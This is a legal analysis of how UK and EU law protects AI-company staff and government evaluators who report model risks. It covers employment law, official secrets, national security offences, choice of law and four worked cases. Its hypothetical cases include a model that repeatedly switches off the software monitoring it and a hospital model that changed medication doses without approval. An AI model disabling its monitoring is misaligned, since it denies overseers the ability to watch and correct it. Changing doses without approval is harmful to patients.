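The employer will usually give some other reason for the dismissal. *Bolton School v Evans* (2006) shows how this can defeat an engineer's claim. A teacher believed that his school's new computer network was insecure, so he broke into it to prove this and then told the headmaster. The school gave him a warning. The Court of Appeal held that the school had punished him for the hacking, not the disclosure, and that the Act does not protect a worker's investigations.

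If the engineer copied the evaluation from a folder she had no permission to open, a developer could use this case to argue that it dismissed her for the copying. Unlike Article 5(b), Part IVA does not excuse the way she acquired a secret. She should report from what she already knows and tell the regulator where to find the documents.

A whistleblower can be protected even if the manager who dismisses her believes a false reason invented by someone else. In *Royal Mail v Jhuti* (2019), a manager responded to a whistleblower's report by building a false case that her work was poor. A second manager believed it and dismissed her. The Supreme Court held that the report was the real reason for the dismissal.

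A dismissed employee can also apply for **interim relief** within seven days of her job ending. The tribunal holds a short hearing to decide whether she has a "pretty good chance" of winning at trial, which is a higher standard than "more likely than not". If she succeeds and the company refuses to take her back, the tribunal can order it to keep paying her until the case ends. She does not have to repay the money if she later loses.

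Seven days is very little time to find a lawyer and prepare evidence, so the engineer should get advice before she makes the report. The Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for an increase in the ordinary deadline for a tribunal claim from three months to six, and she should check which limit was in force when the company retaliated.

### The 2025 study

The government commissioned the accountancy firm Grant Thornton to examine how well this system works, and published the report in July 2025. *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025) draws on evidence collected in late 2023 from 67 publications, six focus groups, and interviews with 14 whistleblowers, eight employers' representatives and 13 representatives of prescribed persons.

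Most of the whistleblowers said their employers had victimised them. They described tribunal proceedings as draining, and felt they had less money and legal knowledge than their employers. Some had spoken up without knowing which conditions they had to meet.

The prescribed-persons system has dealt little with technology. Public administration, health and financial services accounted for 96% of the qualifying disclosures that prescribed persons reported. The tax authority, the Care Quality Commission and the Pensions Regulator dominated their respective sectors. Participants noted that technology has no specific prescribed person, and that workers in general struggle to identify the right one.

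The study cannot show how often whistleblowers suffer. Fourteen interviews are too few to give a rate, and Grant Thornton warn that people whose employers quietly fixed a problem are hard to find, so the evidence over-represents bad experiences. The researchers also tried to extract data from tribunal judgments with a generative AI model, but its output was too inaccurate to use. They reached no overall conclusion on whether the system is effective.

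The minister responsible went slightly further in a written answer, *Disclosure of Information* (Dearden, 2025), and accepted that the framework "may not be operating as effectively as intended".

### Proposals for reform

The government opened a consultation on whistleblowing reform on 12 October 2026 but has not yet changed the law. The consultation will close at 11:59pm on 8 January 2027, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026). The government's response should come in 2027, according to Littler Mendelson's *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026).

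The types of wrongdoing in section 43B may not be enough to cover AI. The government mentions risks to public safety, national security, and the security and resilience of critical infrastructure. National security and critical infrastructure are the more useful additions, since section 43B already covers most threats to public safety.

Another question is whether a worker who goes to a prescribed person should still have to believe that her information is substantially true. Dropping this condition would make it easier to approach a regulator, but Littler Mendelson note that the government also sees risks in a lower threshold, including for employers trying to manage disputes. The change would make little difference to an engineer who ran the test herself, because she already has good reason to believe the result. It would help a colleague who has heard about the test second-hand and wants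 a regulator to check. The case for removing the condition seems strong for disclosures to regulators, because they can investigate before they act, but it would be weaker for disclosures to the press.

Several other proposals would affect AI staff. Withers lists extending the deadline for interim relief from seven days to 14, and protecting more groups, such as job applicants, non-executive directors and some self-employed people. Private employers with 50 or more staff might have to maintain a whistleblowing procedure or face civil penalties. The government doubts that the country needs a central whistleblowing office and suggests that an AI tool could direct workers to the right prescribed person, but this would not help an engineer whose concern falls under no existing body.

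A second consultation, on employment status, closes on the same day. It asks whether people should still count as workers if their contracts let them send a substitute. Such a change could bring some freelance model testers within Part IVA.

Parliament has also considered AI staff specifically. On 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*. The report lists insufficient protection for whistleblowers as the last of ten critical gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety.

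*AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists the former OpenAI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo, who had risked his shares in the company, and Steven Adler among the committee's witnesses on 13 October. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, reports that former employees described commercial pressure, contractual restrictions and financial disincentives that can discourage staff from raising concerns. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave evidence the same afternoon, and developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models.

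The committee wants the government to create protected channels for whistleblowers. It also calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI, with the power to stop a release.

### Whether AI needs its own category

The main argument for an AI category is that AI may pose a serious danger even when no one has broken the law. For this reason, the research organisation LawAI suggested in *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) that California protect anyone who reasonably believes they are reporting a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The argument has less force in the UK than in the US because section 43B already covers dangers to health or safety.

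An express reference to AI would still be useful. An engineer who reports that a model switches off its monitoring software, or that a model could disrupt the banking system, has no obvious category of protected disclosure to rely on. An express reference would also reassure employees who are not lawyers. They should not have to compare the Health and Safety at Work Act with a case about an estate agent's commission before deciding whether to risk their careers.

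AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), written for American legislators, recommends leaving the range of risks open and relying on the whistleblower's reasonable belief. This would avoid a list that new models soon make obsolete. But a broader category could let staff claim protection more often for ordinary disagreements about when a product is ready, and it would make it harder for managers to know which complaints the law protects.

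An AI category would also require a definition of AI, and employers would dispute it. If a hospital's drug-dosing software is dangerous, a nurse's protection should not depend on whether the software uses machine learning. Naming AI in one category might encourage employers to argue that the other categories do not cover AI.

A category for serious risks to national security or critical infrastructure, whatever their cause, would close much of the gap without these problems. But it would help the biologist with the one-in-twenty risk only if Parliament also replaced the word "likely", perhaps by protecting reports of any serious risk. The committee's bill would also help, because any new duty to test models or report incidents would be a legal obligation, and section 43B would automatically cover breaches of it.

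Neither change would give the engineer a suitable recipient before a new regulator exists. The government could add AISI to the list of prescribed persons now, by order, without a new Act. AISI is not a regulator, but the list already includes non-regulators such as MPs. The strongest objection is that AISI depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, and a developer might share less with a body that also hears complaints from its staff. This is a real risk, though a developer that withdrew its cooperation for that reason would attract considerable suspicion.

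## Checking official secrets and national security law

The public interest defence and Part IVA protect an employee from her employer. Neither stops the state from prosecuting her, so she also has to check whether the disclosure is a crime. The Official Secrets Act 1989 does not restrict most AI staff, because it covers certain kinds of government information, not ordinary commercial secrets. If the hospital-software engineer in London ran her test for her employer, using her employer's own methods, she could send the result to a newspaper without breaking this Act, though the company could still sue her. The National Security Act 2023 is more relevant to her because it makes disclosing trade secrets for a foreign power an offence.

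### Who the 1989 Act binds

The *Official Secrets Act 1989* applies to everyone, but to differing extents, as the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2019) explain. Its strictest rules cover members of the security and intelligence services and people a minister has notified in writing. A minister can notify someone whose work is connected with those services if national security requires it, and the notice lasts five years unless the minister renews or revokes it. Looser rules apply to Crown servants, such as civil servants, soldiers and police officers, and to government contractors. Anyone else can commit an offence under section 5 by passing on protected information that has reached them.

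**An AISI employee** is a civil servant and therefore a Crown servant. If she works closely with an intelligence agency, a minister may also notify her that stricter secrecy rules apply to her. She would then commit an offence by disclosing anything she learned through her job about that agency's work, even if the disclosure did no harm.

**An outside evaluator under an AISI contract** is a government contractor. Section 12 covers anyone who provides services for a minister's purposes or is employed in providing them, so it includes both the owner of a small testing firm and the testers she employs. An academic with an AISI research grant is harder to classify, because publicly funded research is not obviously a service for a minister's purposes.

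A developer's employee who works on a defence contract is also a government contractor, but only for information she has because of that contract. If she adapts a model for the army and also tests the commercial version, the rules for contractors cover only what she learns from the army work.

**A developer's employee with no government work** has only section 5 to consider. It applies if she receives protected information that an official or contractor either leaked or entrusted to her in confidence. Suppose AISI gives her company, in confidence, a list of attack methods that an intelligence agency collected, so that the company can train its model to refuse them. She commits an offence if she publishes the list when she knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, that the Act protects it and that publishing it would be damaging.

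Many developers voluntarily let AISI test their models. Section 12 does not mention payment or a written contract, so a prosecutor could argue that an engineer who helps AISI run its tests is providing a service to a minister. Even if that argument succeeded, the Act would cover what she learned from AISI, such as its test methods, but not her company's own results.

Crown servants often sign a form acknowledging their duties, according to *Chapter 32 additional material*, Oxford University Press' supplement to a law textbook for journalists. Signing makes no legal difference. The Act binds a contractor who never signed, and signing does not make a company's commercial secret an official one.

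### What information the Act protects

| Category | What it covers | What harm the prosecution must show |
|---|---|---|
| **Security and intelligence** (section 1) | The work of the security and intelligence services, work in support of them, and information they hold | None for members and notified people. For other Crown servants and contractors, damage to the services' work |
| **Defence** (section 2) | The armed forces, their equipment and research on it, and military planning | Harm to the forces' capability, members or equipment, or to UK interests or citizens abroad |
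| **International relations** (section 3) | Relations between states, and confidential information from another state or an international organisation | Harm to UK interests or citizens abroad |
| **Crime** (section 4) | Information whose disclosure leads to an offence, helps a prisoner escape or hinders the police, and material obtained under interception and similar warrants | One of those effects, or nothing further for material obtained under a warrant |

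In every category that requires harm, the prosecution need only show that harm was likely. For information on security and intelligence, it can instead show that the document belongs to a class whose disclosure would usually be damaging. Where another state supplied information in confidence, that fact alone may be enough to show that harm was likely.

A defendant has a defence if she did not know, and had no reasonable cause to believe, that the information fell into a protected category or that disclosing it would cause the harm in question. As worded, the Act requires her to prove this. In *R v Keogh* (2007), however, the Court of Appeal held that a defendant charged under section 2 or 3 need only produce enough evidence to raise the defence, which the prosecution must then disprove.

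### When an AI test result is an official secret

A result is covered only if it fits one of the categories, whether or not it is marked "secret". For example, AISI, rather than the developer, might find that the model can break into hospital systems. If an intelligence agency supplied the list of weaknesses, the result probably relates to security or intelligence. If the US government shared it in confidence, it comes under international relations. The defence category is less likely to cover a hospital test, but it would cover a test of whether a model that plans drone flights for the army obeys an order to stop.

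If AISI ran the test alone, section 4 is the main risk. The prompts that make the model attack a hospital would help a criminal, so publishing them could count as likely to result in an offence. The finding alone is less useful to a criminal, who would still have to work out the prompts. But if the model is already on sale and the evaluator names the vulnerable software, a prosecutor could argue that publishing even the finding encourages an attack. She would take less legal risk by saying only that a model failed a test of its hacking abilities and that the developer knew.

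Some government information about AI falls outside every category in the Act. Suppose a minister's adviser emails AISI to ask it to delay an unflattering report until after an investment announcement. An official who leaks the email may lose her job, but embarrassment to a minister is not among the harms the Act lists.

### Authority to disclose, and penalties

The main offences require disclosure "without lawful authority", which section 7 defines differently for each group. An AISI employee has authority only if the disclosure is in accordance with her official duty. A contractor needs official authorisation, unless the disclosure serves the purposes of the contract and breaks no official restriction. The outside evaluator can therefore send her full results to the AISI official who manages the contract, but she cannot decide for herself to send them to the EU's AI Office.

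Anyone else may disclose the information to a Crown servant for the purposes of the Crown servant's official functions. If the developer's managers ignore the intelligence agency's list of attack methods and release an unsafe model, the employee who received the list can therefore tell AISI or the police without committing an offence. But prescribed persons under employment law are not automatically authorised recipients, so she cannot assume that she may show the list to every regulator among them.

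The maximum sentence for a leak is two years in prison. *Report of the Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation* (Hall, 2025) contrasts this with the maximum of life for spying under the 2023 Act. Most prosecutions under the 1989 Act need the Attorney General's consent. A British citizen can commit the main offences abroad, so a British evaluator could still commit one by sending her email from Paris. A lesser offence under section 8 covers Crown servants and contractors who keep protected documents when they should not, so she risks committing it if she takes a copy home as evidence.

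### R v Shayler

David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, left the country in August 1997, and a newspaper began publishing his articles about the service the next day. The state later charged him with three offences under sections 1 and 4. He wanted to argue at trial that his disclosures had served the public interest, but the judge ruled this out before a jury heard the case. Shayler appealed.

In March 2002 the House of Lords held that neither section allows a public interest defence. The prosecution did not have to prove that his disclosures had caused damage, and the only defences in those sections concerned what the defendant knew about the information. The judges thought Parliament's wording left no room for a further defence.

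Shayler also argued that a law with no such defence breached his right to freedom of expression under Article 10. The Lords accepted that the Act restricted this right, but considered the restriction proportionate because the ban was not absolute. As a former officer, he could have taken his concerns to Crown servants with the power to act on them, including the police, senior law officers and ministers. He could also have asked for official authorisation to tell a wider audience. If officials refused unreasonably, a court could review their decision and would have to examine closely whether it was proportionate.

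That reasoning depends on the official routes working. Someone who knows of a danger six weeks before a release may not get an answer from officials in time. The Lords also decided *Shayler* six years before the European Court of Human Rights set out its whistleblower criteria in *Guja*, which require a court to examine the particular disclosure. A defendant today could argue that convicting her would be disproportionate even if the Act as a whole is compatible with Article 10, but no UK court has departed from *Shayler*.

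There may be a narrow exception for emergencies. Earlier in the case, the Court of Appeal said that the defence of necessity could in principle apply to official secrets, as The Independent's *Shayler tells Lords that secrets act breaches freedom of expression* reported. It did not help Shayler, because he had not been responding to an imminent threat to life. An AISI evaluator who saw an attack on a hospital under way and rang the hospital would have a much better argument. But the Lords did not endorse everything the Court of Appeal had said about necessity. The threat from a release planned for next month would also probably not be imminent enough.

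A jury convicted Shayler in November 2002. The judge sentenced him to six months in prison, according to the law firm Payne Hicks Beach. The firm finds it "arguably odd" that the Act has no public interest defence when the law of confidence does.

### The proposed public interest defence

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, at first opposed such a defence, taking the provisional view in 2017 that the problems would outweigh the benefits. Academics rejected this view in the Information Law and Policy Centre's *Any reform to the law on official secrets must provide robust protection* (2017) and asked for a defence for journalists acting in the public interest and for their sources.

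In its final report, the Law Commission (2020) changed its mind and recommended a defence for anyone charged with an unauthorised disclosure under the 1989 Act, including civilians and journalists. The defendant would have to show that both the subject and the manner of the disclosure were in the public interest, according to The Independent's *Public interest defence must be created for leakers violating Official Secrets Act*. An evaluator who sent a redacted result to one responsible recipient would therefore have a better case than one who put the full file online.

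The Commission also wanted an independent commissioner to investigate reports of serious wrongdoing that people could not lawfully make public. SCL's *Law Commission issues final report on protection of official data* explains that this commissioner would also decide how much of the outcome to disclose. Public servants would be able to use the defence in court as a last resort.

Other recommendations would have been less favourable to leakers. The Law Commission proposed that prosecutors of Crown servants and contractors should have to prove a culpable state of mind, such as knowing that the disclosure would cause damage, instead of proving damage itself. It also asked Parliament to consider longer sentences for the most serious leaks. An AISI employee who supports the package for its new defence would also be supporting these changes.

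The government has not adopted these proposals. It replaced the older spying laws in 2023 but left the 1989 Act unchanged, which Hall attributes to a wish to avoid the "thorny issue" of a whistleblower defence. In March 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said in a written answer that ministers were not considering reform because existing frameworks gave appropriate protection (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *National Security*, 2026).

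Opponents of a defence argue that an insider usually knows only some of the facts. An evaluator may think that officials are ignoring a dangerous flaw when they are quietly helping hospitals to fix it. Once she discloses the information, the verdict cannot make it secret again. The prosecution might also have to reveal further secrets to answer her defence in court.

Supporters reply that internal routes are least reliable when senior officials are responsible for the wrongdoing. Australia, Canada and New Zealand have similar defences without disastrous results, according to PoliticsHome's *Without protections, spy law reform will criminalise journalists and civil servants*. Canada's defence generally requires the person to have tried official channels first, which partly addresses the worry about insiders who know only some of the facts.

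The case for the defence seems stronger, provided Parliament limits it to careful disclosures and does not leave "public interest" entirely open. For AI staff, though, the commissioner might matter more. A defence helps an evaluator only after the police have charged her, whereas a commissioner with technical staff could tell her before the release whether anyone is dealing with the problem.

### Protected information and trade secrets under the 2023 Act

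The *National Security Act 2023* applies to anyone, including an engineer who has never worked for the government. Section 1, the modern spying offence, covers "protected information", meaning information to which someone restricts access, or could reasonably be expected to, to protect the UK's safety or interests. A private company can impose the restriction. If a developer restricts access to a biological weapons evaluation because terrorists could use it, that evaluation may qualify.

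The person must also act for a foreign power or intend to benefit one, and must have a purpose that she knows or ought to know is prejudicial to the UK's safety or interests. Warning a regulator about a threat to hospitals is not obviously prejudicial. But Hall notes that, under a 1960s case about protesters at an air base, government policy determines what the UK's interests are. If ministers want to keep a flaw secret while hospitals repair it, the engineer's sincere belief that publicity is better for the country will not be decisive.

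Section 2, which carries up to 14 years in prison, is more worrying for AI whistleblowers because the prosecution does not have to prove any prejudice to the UK. It has to prove the following:

1. **The information is a trade secret.** Experts in the field do not generally know it, it has actual or potential economic value that would suffer if they did, and one could reasonably expect someone to protect it.
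2. **The person obtained, copied, recorded, kept or disclosed it**, or gave someone access to it.
3. **She had no authority to do so**, and knew this or ought to have known it.
4. **The foreign power condition is met.** She acted for or on behalf of a foreign power, and knew or ought to have known this, or she intended to benefit one.

This definition of a trade secret is wider than the one in civil law because it requires that one could expect protective measures, not that the company took any.

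The offence also does not require a completed leak. An engineer who copies the evaluation intending to benefit a foreign power has committed the offence, even if she then decides not to pass it on.

In July 2026, the National Security (State Threats) Act 2026 extended both offences to conduct for any body that the government has designated because of its involvement in hostile activity for a foreign state (Home Office, *National Security (State Threats) Bill Explanatory Notes*, 2026). The first bodies designated included Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and Russia's GRU Volunteer Corps (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Hybrid threats in the OSCE region*, 2026), and none was a regulator.

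Journalists objected that they might commit a crime by interviewing a source, and Parliament then added a defence, during the debates, for people with a reasonable excuse for receiving information from a designated body. Wiggin's *National Security Act* (2026) describes the change. Section 2 has no equivalent defence for whistleblowers.

### Reporting to a foreign regulator or the AI Office

Suppose the London engineer sends her evaluation, without her employer's consent, to a German government agency that supervises AI. The evaluation is probably a trade secret, and the agency is a foreign power because section 32 includes an "agency or authority of a foreign government". Whether she commits an offence therefore depends mainly on her relationship with the agency and her intentions.

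If she reports on her own initiative, she is not acting on the agency's behalf in any ordinary sense, so the prosecution would have to show that she intended to benefit a foreign power. She can argue that she meant to benefit patients and that any help to the German state was incidental. This is a good argument, but the Act does not define "benefit", and Hall thinks that small acts may be enough, so helping an agency to enforce its laws could count.

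Her legal position gets worse if an investigator writes back to ask for the scoring method. Conduct counts as being for a foreign power if that power instigated it or collaborated in it, even if the person's motive was good. A written request is useful evidence under the EU's Whistleblower Directive that a disclosure was necessary, but it may also help to prove an offence by someone in London.

The AI Office is harder to classify, but the EU does not seem to be a "foreign power". The 1989 Act mentions international organisations separately from states, so Parliament knew how to include them, but the 2023 definition does not mention them. Hall suggests that the EU could in principle qualify because the definition covers authorities that administer the affairs of an area abroad, but the AI Office enforces one set of rules, which is hardly administering the affairs of an area. Still, if the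 engineer expects the Office to pass her evaluation to national governments, a prosecutor could argue that she intended to benefit those governments.

Section 2 can apply to an employee in the EU. Conduct wholly outside the UK is an offence only if a UK person or company holds or controls the trade secret. An engineer in Munich who works for a company incorporated in England could therefore make a report that German law protects and, on a literal reading of section 2, still commit an offence under UK law.

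A prosecution for an honest report to a regulator is unlikely. The government aimed section 2 at states that steal technology, and the Attorney General must consent to any prosecution in England and Wales. Hall warns, however, that people worried about breaking the law will take limited comfort from being told they won't be prosecuted. He adds that only the foreign power condition keeps responsible journalists who handle leaked trade secrets from committing this offence.

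The engineer can reduce the risk by going to a UK body first. If she also contacts a foreign authority, she should describe the danger without disclosing the scoring method, prompts or weights, and get legal advice before answering a request for more information. A summary is not completely safe, because the test result may itself be a trade secret, but it gives a prosecutor much less to rely on. She should also check whether the recipient is part of an intelligence agency, as some countries' cyber security authorities are, because the separate offence of assisting a foreign intelligence service has no foreign power condition.

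### When the disclosure is itself a crime

Under section 43B(3) of the Employment Rights Act 1996, a disclosure does not qualify for protection if the worker commits an offence by making it. Part IVA therefore does not protect an AISI employee from dismissal if she unlawfully gives a newspaper an intelligence agency's test result, even if the result is accurate and lives are at risk. She also loses section 43J's protection against confidentiality clauses.

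This rule is harsher than the rest of Part IVA. A worker keeps her protection if she reasonably but wrongly thinks that her employer has broken the law, but if she makes the same kind of mistake about whether her own disclosure is lawful, she keeps it only if the criminal law excuses the mistake. Section 43B(3) does not mention a conviction, so a tribunal may have to decide whether she committed an offence that nobody has prosecuted.

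Section 43B(3) covers every kind of offence, and the Law Commission notes that many disclosure offences fall outside the 1989 Act. For example, an engineer who hands over patient records without permission may commit an offence under the Data Protection Act 2018. That Act has a public interest defence. If the defence applies, she has committed no offence and section 43B(3) does not affect her.

If an engineer reports to a foreign regulator, the two Acts lead to a circular argument. She could say that her disclosure was not "unauthorised" under section 2 of the 2023 Act, because employment law prevents her company from forbidding it. The company would answer that employment law protects the disclosure only if it is not an offence. No court appears to have resolved this, and an engineer who reports to a UK body does not need to raise it.

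Adding national security risks to the subjects in section 43B would help a developer's employee who discovers that a foreign state has stolen model weights, but it would do nothing for an official whose evidence is an official secret unless Parliament also changed section 43B(3).

### Lawful routes for officials and contractors

An AISI employee can raise a concern with her manager or with one of her department's nominated officers, who advise staff on the Civil Service Code. The Code forbids civil servants to mislead ministers or to ignore inconvenient facts when giving advice. If AISI's managers leave the hospital result out of a briefing, she should describe the problem in those terms, because a complaint that the release is too risky may look like an ordinary policy disagreement. If the department's response is unreasonable, she can complain to the independent Civil Service Commission.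 The Code also tells civil servants to report evidence of crime to the police or another appropriate authority.

None of this permits her to circulate classified documents. She should first ask a nominated officer which people are cleared to read them, and write her complaint so it makes sense without them. Even her lawyer may need official authorisation to see protected information. If she believes hospitals must know, she can ask for authorisation to tell them and, under *Shayler*, challenge a refusal in court.

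Disclosures within these limits are lawful, so section 43B(3) does not apply, and Part IVA can protect her if her managers retaliate. But the Employment Rights Act excludes members of the intelligence services from Part IVA altogether. Jarvis's written answer refers to "established channels" through which they can raise concerns.

The outside evaluator has fewer options. She is not a civil servant, so she cannot complain to the Civil Service Commission under the Code. She can tell her own firm only what the contract allows, and the AISI official who manages that contract may be the person she wants to complain about. Before she starts work, she should ask AISI to name a second official, outside the project team, whom she may tell about concerns. If the contract records that permission, she will not have to argue later that she had lawful authority.

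## Four worked cases

An engineer in London may work for a Californian company's subsidiary and send her report to a regulator in Brussels. Before she applies any of the tests, she needs to know which country's law governs each claim. Different rules determine this for her contract, a trade-secret lawsuit and a dismissal claim, so the governing law may not be the same for all three.

### Which country's law applies

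Article 8 of the *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), usually called Rome I, is the main rule on which country's law governs an employment contract. A company and an employee may choose that law, but their choice cannot remove protection that she could not have signed away under the law that would otherwise apply. That is normally the law of the country where she habitually works, and a temporary posting elsewhere does not change it. An engineer in Paris whose contract names Californian law therefore keeps her French whistleblower protection, even during three months at the London office. The UK kept this rule after Brexit.

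Article 8 covers only employment contracts. If a court treats a share agreement with the American parent as a separate contract, the parties' choice of Californian law will usually stand.

A trade-secret claim that does not rest on a contract falls under *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007), or Rome II, which the UK kept. By default, the law of the country where the direct damage occurs applies. If both sides habitually live or operate in one country, that country's law applies instead. A court can also apply the law of a country with a manifestly closer connection to the case, for example through an employment contract.

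The Court of Appeal's decision in *Playtech Software Limited v Realtime SIA & Anor* (2025) shows what counts as direct damage. An English games company accused a developer in Latvia of using an old login to look at unreleased games for a rival. About 94% of the alleged logins came from Latvia and none from the UK. The company argued that it lost licence revenue in England, but the court held that this loss was only an indirect consequence and that Latvian law applied. In an earlier case about a former employee's disclosure, the same court held that the damage occurred in China, where a rival received the secret.

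On that reasoning, an engineer who emails a secret to the AI Office might cause the direct damage in Belgium. A court would more likely rely on her employment contract and apply the law of the country where she works, though the court in *Playtech* left open how much weight a contract carries. Lost sales in California would not make Californian law apply. However, Rome I and Rome II bind only courts in the UK and in EU states that take part in them, so a parent company that sued in California would face different rules.

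UK employment rights have their own geographical limits, which the House of Lords set out in *Lawson v Serco* (2006). They normally cover people who work in Great Britain or who travel for work but are based there. People who work abroad have them only in exceptional cases. In *Ravat v Halliburton Manufacturing and Services Ltd* (2012), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of an accountant who alternated 28 days of work in Libya with 28 days of rest at home in Preston. His employer paid him in sterling, deducted UK tax and handled his dismissal from Aberdeen. The court let his claim proceed because his job had a strong enough connection with Britain and its employment law.

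In *Smania v Standard Chartered Bank*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal applied the same limits to whistleblowers and rejected a claim from a banker in Singapore. A researcher who lives in Lisbon and works remotely for a London developer will therefore probably have to rely on Portuguese law. *The territorial scope of employment legislation and choice of law* (Grušić, 2012) criticises *Lawson* for separating the reach of these rights from the ordinary rules on choice of law. As a result of that separation, English law can govern the researcher's contract while she has no right to complain of unfair dismissal in Britain.

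Under section 43B(2) of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, it does not matter where the wrongdoing happened or which country's law applies to it. A London engineer can therefore report a breach of the EU's AI Act as a breach of a legal obligation, provided the Act binds the company.

### Case 1: a Paris employee reports to the AI Office

A company's general-purpose model runs the medication system of a hospital in Lyon. The model is large enough to count as a systemic risk. In October 2026 it changed several doses without approval, and two patients suffered serious injuries. The company reproduced the fault in a 12-page evaluation, quietly fixed it and told no regulator. On 1 December an engineer in Paris sends the evaluation to the AI Office through its whistleblower tool.

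1. **Is the evaluation a trade secret?** Probably, because it describes unpublished test methods.
2. **Did she report a breach that the Whistleblower Directive covers?** Yes. Article 55 of the AI Act required the company to report the incident. French law also protects reports of threats to the general interest, so she does not depend on whether parliament has updated a list of EU laws.
3. **Did she choose a permitted recipient?** Yes. A report to an EU body has the same protection as one to a national authority.
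4. **Did she reasonably think it necessary to send all 12 pages?** Probably, because the Office needs to see how the fault occurred.
5. **Did she commit a crime?** Probably not. The report contains nothing classified, and the Directive excludes liability of any kind for it.

Her disclosure is lawful, and the company may not dismiss her for it. If the company sues, she should also plead the French version of Article 5(b), although that version requires good faith.

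The AI Office should confirm receipt within seven working days, by 10 December, and say by 21 December whether it can handle the case. She should get feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. She could also send a summary to France's Défenseur des droits to start the deadlines that bind national authorities. Koivula and Koch say it redirects complaints outside its own fields. If the company dismisses her anyway, she normally has 12 months to challenge the dismissal.

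The weakest point is the link between the model and the injuries. If a nurse entered the wrong doses, there may have been no serious incident to report. The engineer is still protected if her belief was reasonable, so she should include the page that shows the model making the changes.

**If she also attaches the model weights**, her disclosure of the evaluation remains protected, but her disclosure of the weights is not, because she did not need them to reveal the company's silence. The company can sue over the weights and has a separate reason to dismiss her.

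### Case 2: a London employee reports to the AI Office and AISI

A colleague in London has the same evaluation and an English-law contract with the company's UK subsidiary. She emails her manager to say that the company must report the incident. A week later, after getting no answer, she sends all 12 pages to the AI Office and AISI.

1. **Did she owe a duty of confidence?** Yes, under her contract.
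2. **Does the public interest outweigh it?** Probably. Patients have already suffered harm, and both recipients have a proper interest in the information. The English cases about reports to regulators concern British ones, but the regulator for this breach is in Brussels.
3. **Did she make a protected disclosure?** Probably. Her information tends to show a danger to health and, through section 43B(2), a breach of the AI Act. Neither recipient is a prescribed person, so she has to satisfy section 43G. Her email to her manager meets one of its conditions.
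4. **Did she commit a crime?** Probably not. AISI is a UK body, and the AI Office does not seem to be a "foreign power" under the National Security Act.

She cannot rely on the Whistleblower Directive. According to AIWI, its protection from retaliation covers people whose contracts are under EU law. A Paris employee on a short posting to London could still rely on it, because French law would continue to protect her.

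If the company dismisses her, she has seven days to apply for interim relief and six months to bring the full claim. The six-month limit, up from three months, applies to dismissals and other acts on or after 1 October 2026, according to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*.

An ordinary unfair dismissal claim is a useful fallback if the tribunal decides that the report was not the main reason for the dismissal. It currently requires two years' service. Forbes Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) explains that the requirement falls to six months on 1 January 2027, when the limit on compensation also ends. An engineer with one year's service could therefore have no ordinary claim if the company dismissed her in late December 2026, but have one if it waited until January.

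The weakest part of her case is that she sent a second full copy of the evidence to AISI. AISI cannot order the company to do anything, and the AI Office already had the evidence. A tribunal might accept that her report to the AI Office was reasonable but ask why AISI needed more than a summary.

If she had never told her employer, she could still satisfy section 43G by showing that she reasonably feared retaliation. Otherwise she would probably have to show under section 43H that the problem was exceptionally serious, which is harder after the company has fixed the fault. She could lose her protection from dismissal, but her defence to a breach-of-confidence claim would hardly change.

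### Case 3: a Berlin employee tells a newspaper

A developer in Berlin uses an unreleased model to plan its research experiments. The model repeatedly switches off the software that monitors it. Managers know this but keep using the model because fixing the problem would delay them by a month. They do not intend to sell the model or any product that depends on it, so the AI Act apparently does not apply. An engineer gives a newspaper two pages of the incident log and an email in which a manager calls the monitoring a waste of time.

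1. **Did she disclose a trade secret?** Probably in the log. The manager's opinion is unlikely to be one.
2. **Does the German version of Article 5(b) excuse her?** Probably, even though the use was lawful and she went straight to the press. A judge might still see a poor technical decision rather than misconduct.
3. **Does the Whistleblower Directive protect her?** Probably not. If the Act does not apply, she has reported no breach. If it does apply, she went public without reporting to an authority, and would have to show an imminent or manifest danger.
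4. **Does Article 10 of the Convention protect her?** This is uncertain. The managers' conduct looks reprehensible even if it is lawful, but a court may ask why she did not try the AI Office first.
5. **Did she commit a crime?** Probably not. Even if the exception failed, she did not act from any of the motives that the German offence requires.

The company could lose its trade-secret claim and still win the dispute over her job. In that dispute, a labour court would weigh her interests against the company's, guided by *Heinisch* and *Halet*. She has three weeks from receiving written notice of dismissal to challenge it in court, far less time than her colleague in London has.

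Going straight to the newspaper is her weakest point. If she had first reported to the external reporting office at Germany's Federal Office of Justice, she could have expected feedback within three to six months. Even if that office had told her the matter was outside its remit, a labour court would have found it much easier to accept that she had no realistic alternative to the press.

**Suppose instead that she acts out of a personal grievance.** The company refused her a promotion, and her messages show that she mainly wanted to damage it. The trade-secret exception still protects her, because under German law it does not depend on her purpose. She would probably lose her case against dismissal, because courts consider good faith under Article 10. If a court rejects the trade-secret exception, she could also be prosecuted, because intent to harm the business is one of the listed motives.

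### Case 4: an AISI evaluator goes to a Member of Parliament

A tester works for a small firm under contract to AISI. Her test uses an intelligence agency's list of weaknesses in hospital networks, and it shows that a model already on sale can exploit most of them. The AISI official in charge says the matter is being dealt with. A month later the model is still on sale, and the tester shows four pages of results to her MP, who is not a minister.

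1. **Does the Official Secrets Act 1989 cover the results?** Yes. She is a government contractor, and they relate to intelligence.
2. **Did she have authority to disclose them?** No. AISI had not authorised it, and showing them to an MP was not part of the contract.
3. **Was the disclosure damaging?** Probably. The results indicate which weaknesses the agency knows about.
4. **Can she argue that she acted in the public interest?** Not as a defence to the criminal charge, after *Shayler*.
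5. **Does employment law protect her?** No, if she committed an offence. Section 43B(3) then removes her protection, even though MPs are prescribed persons.

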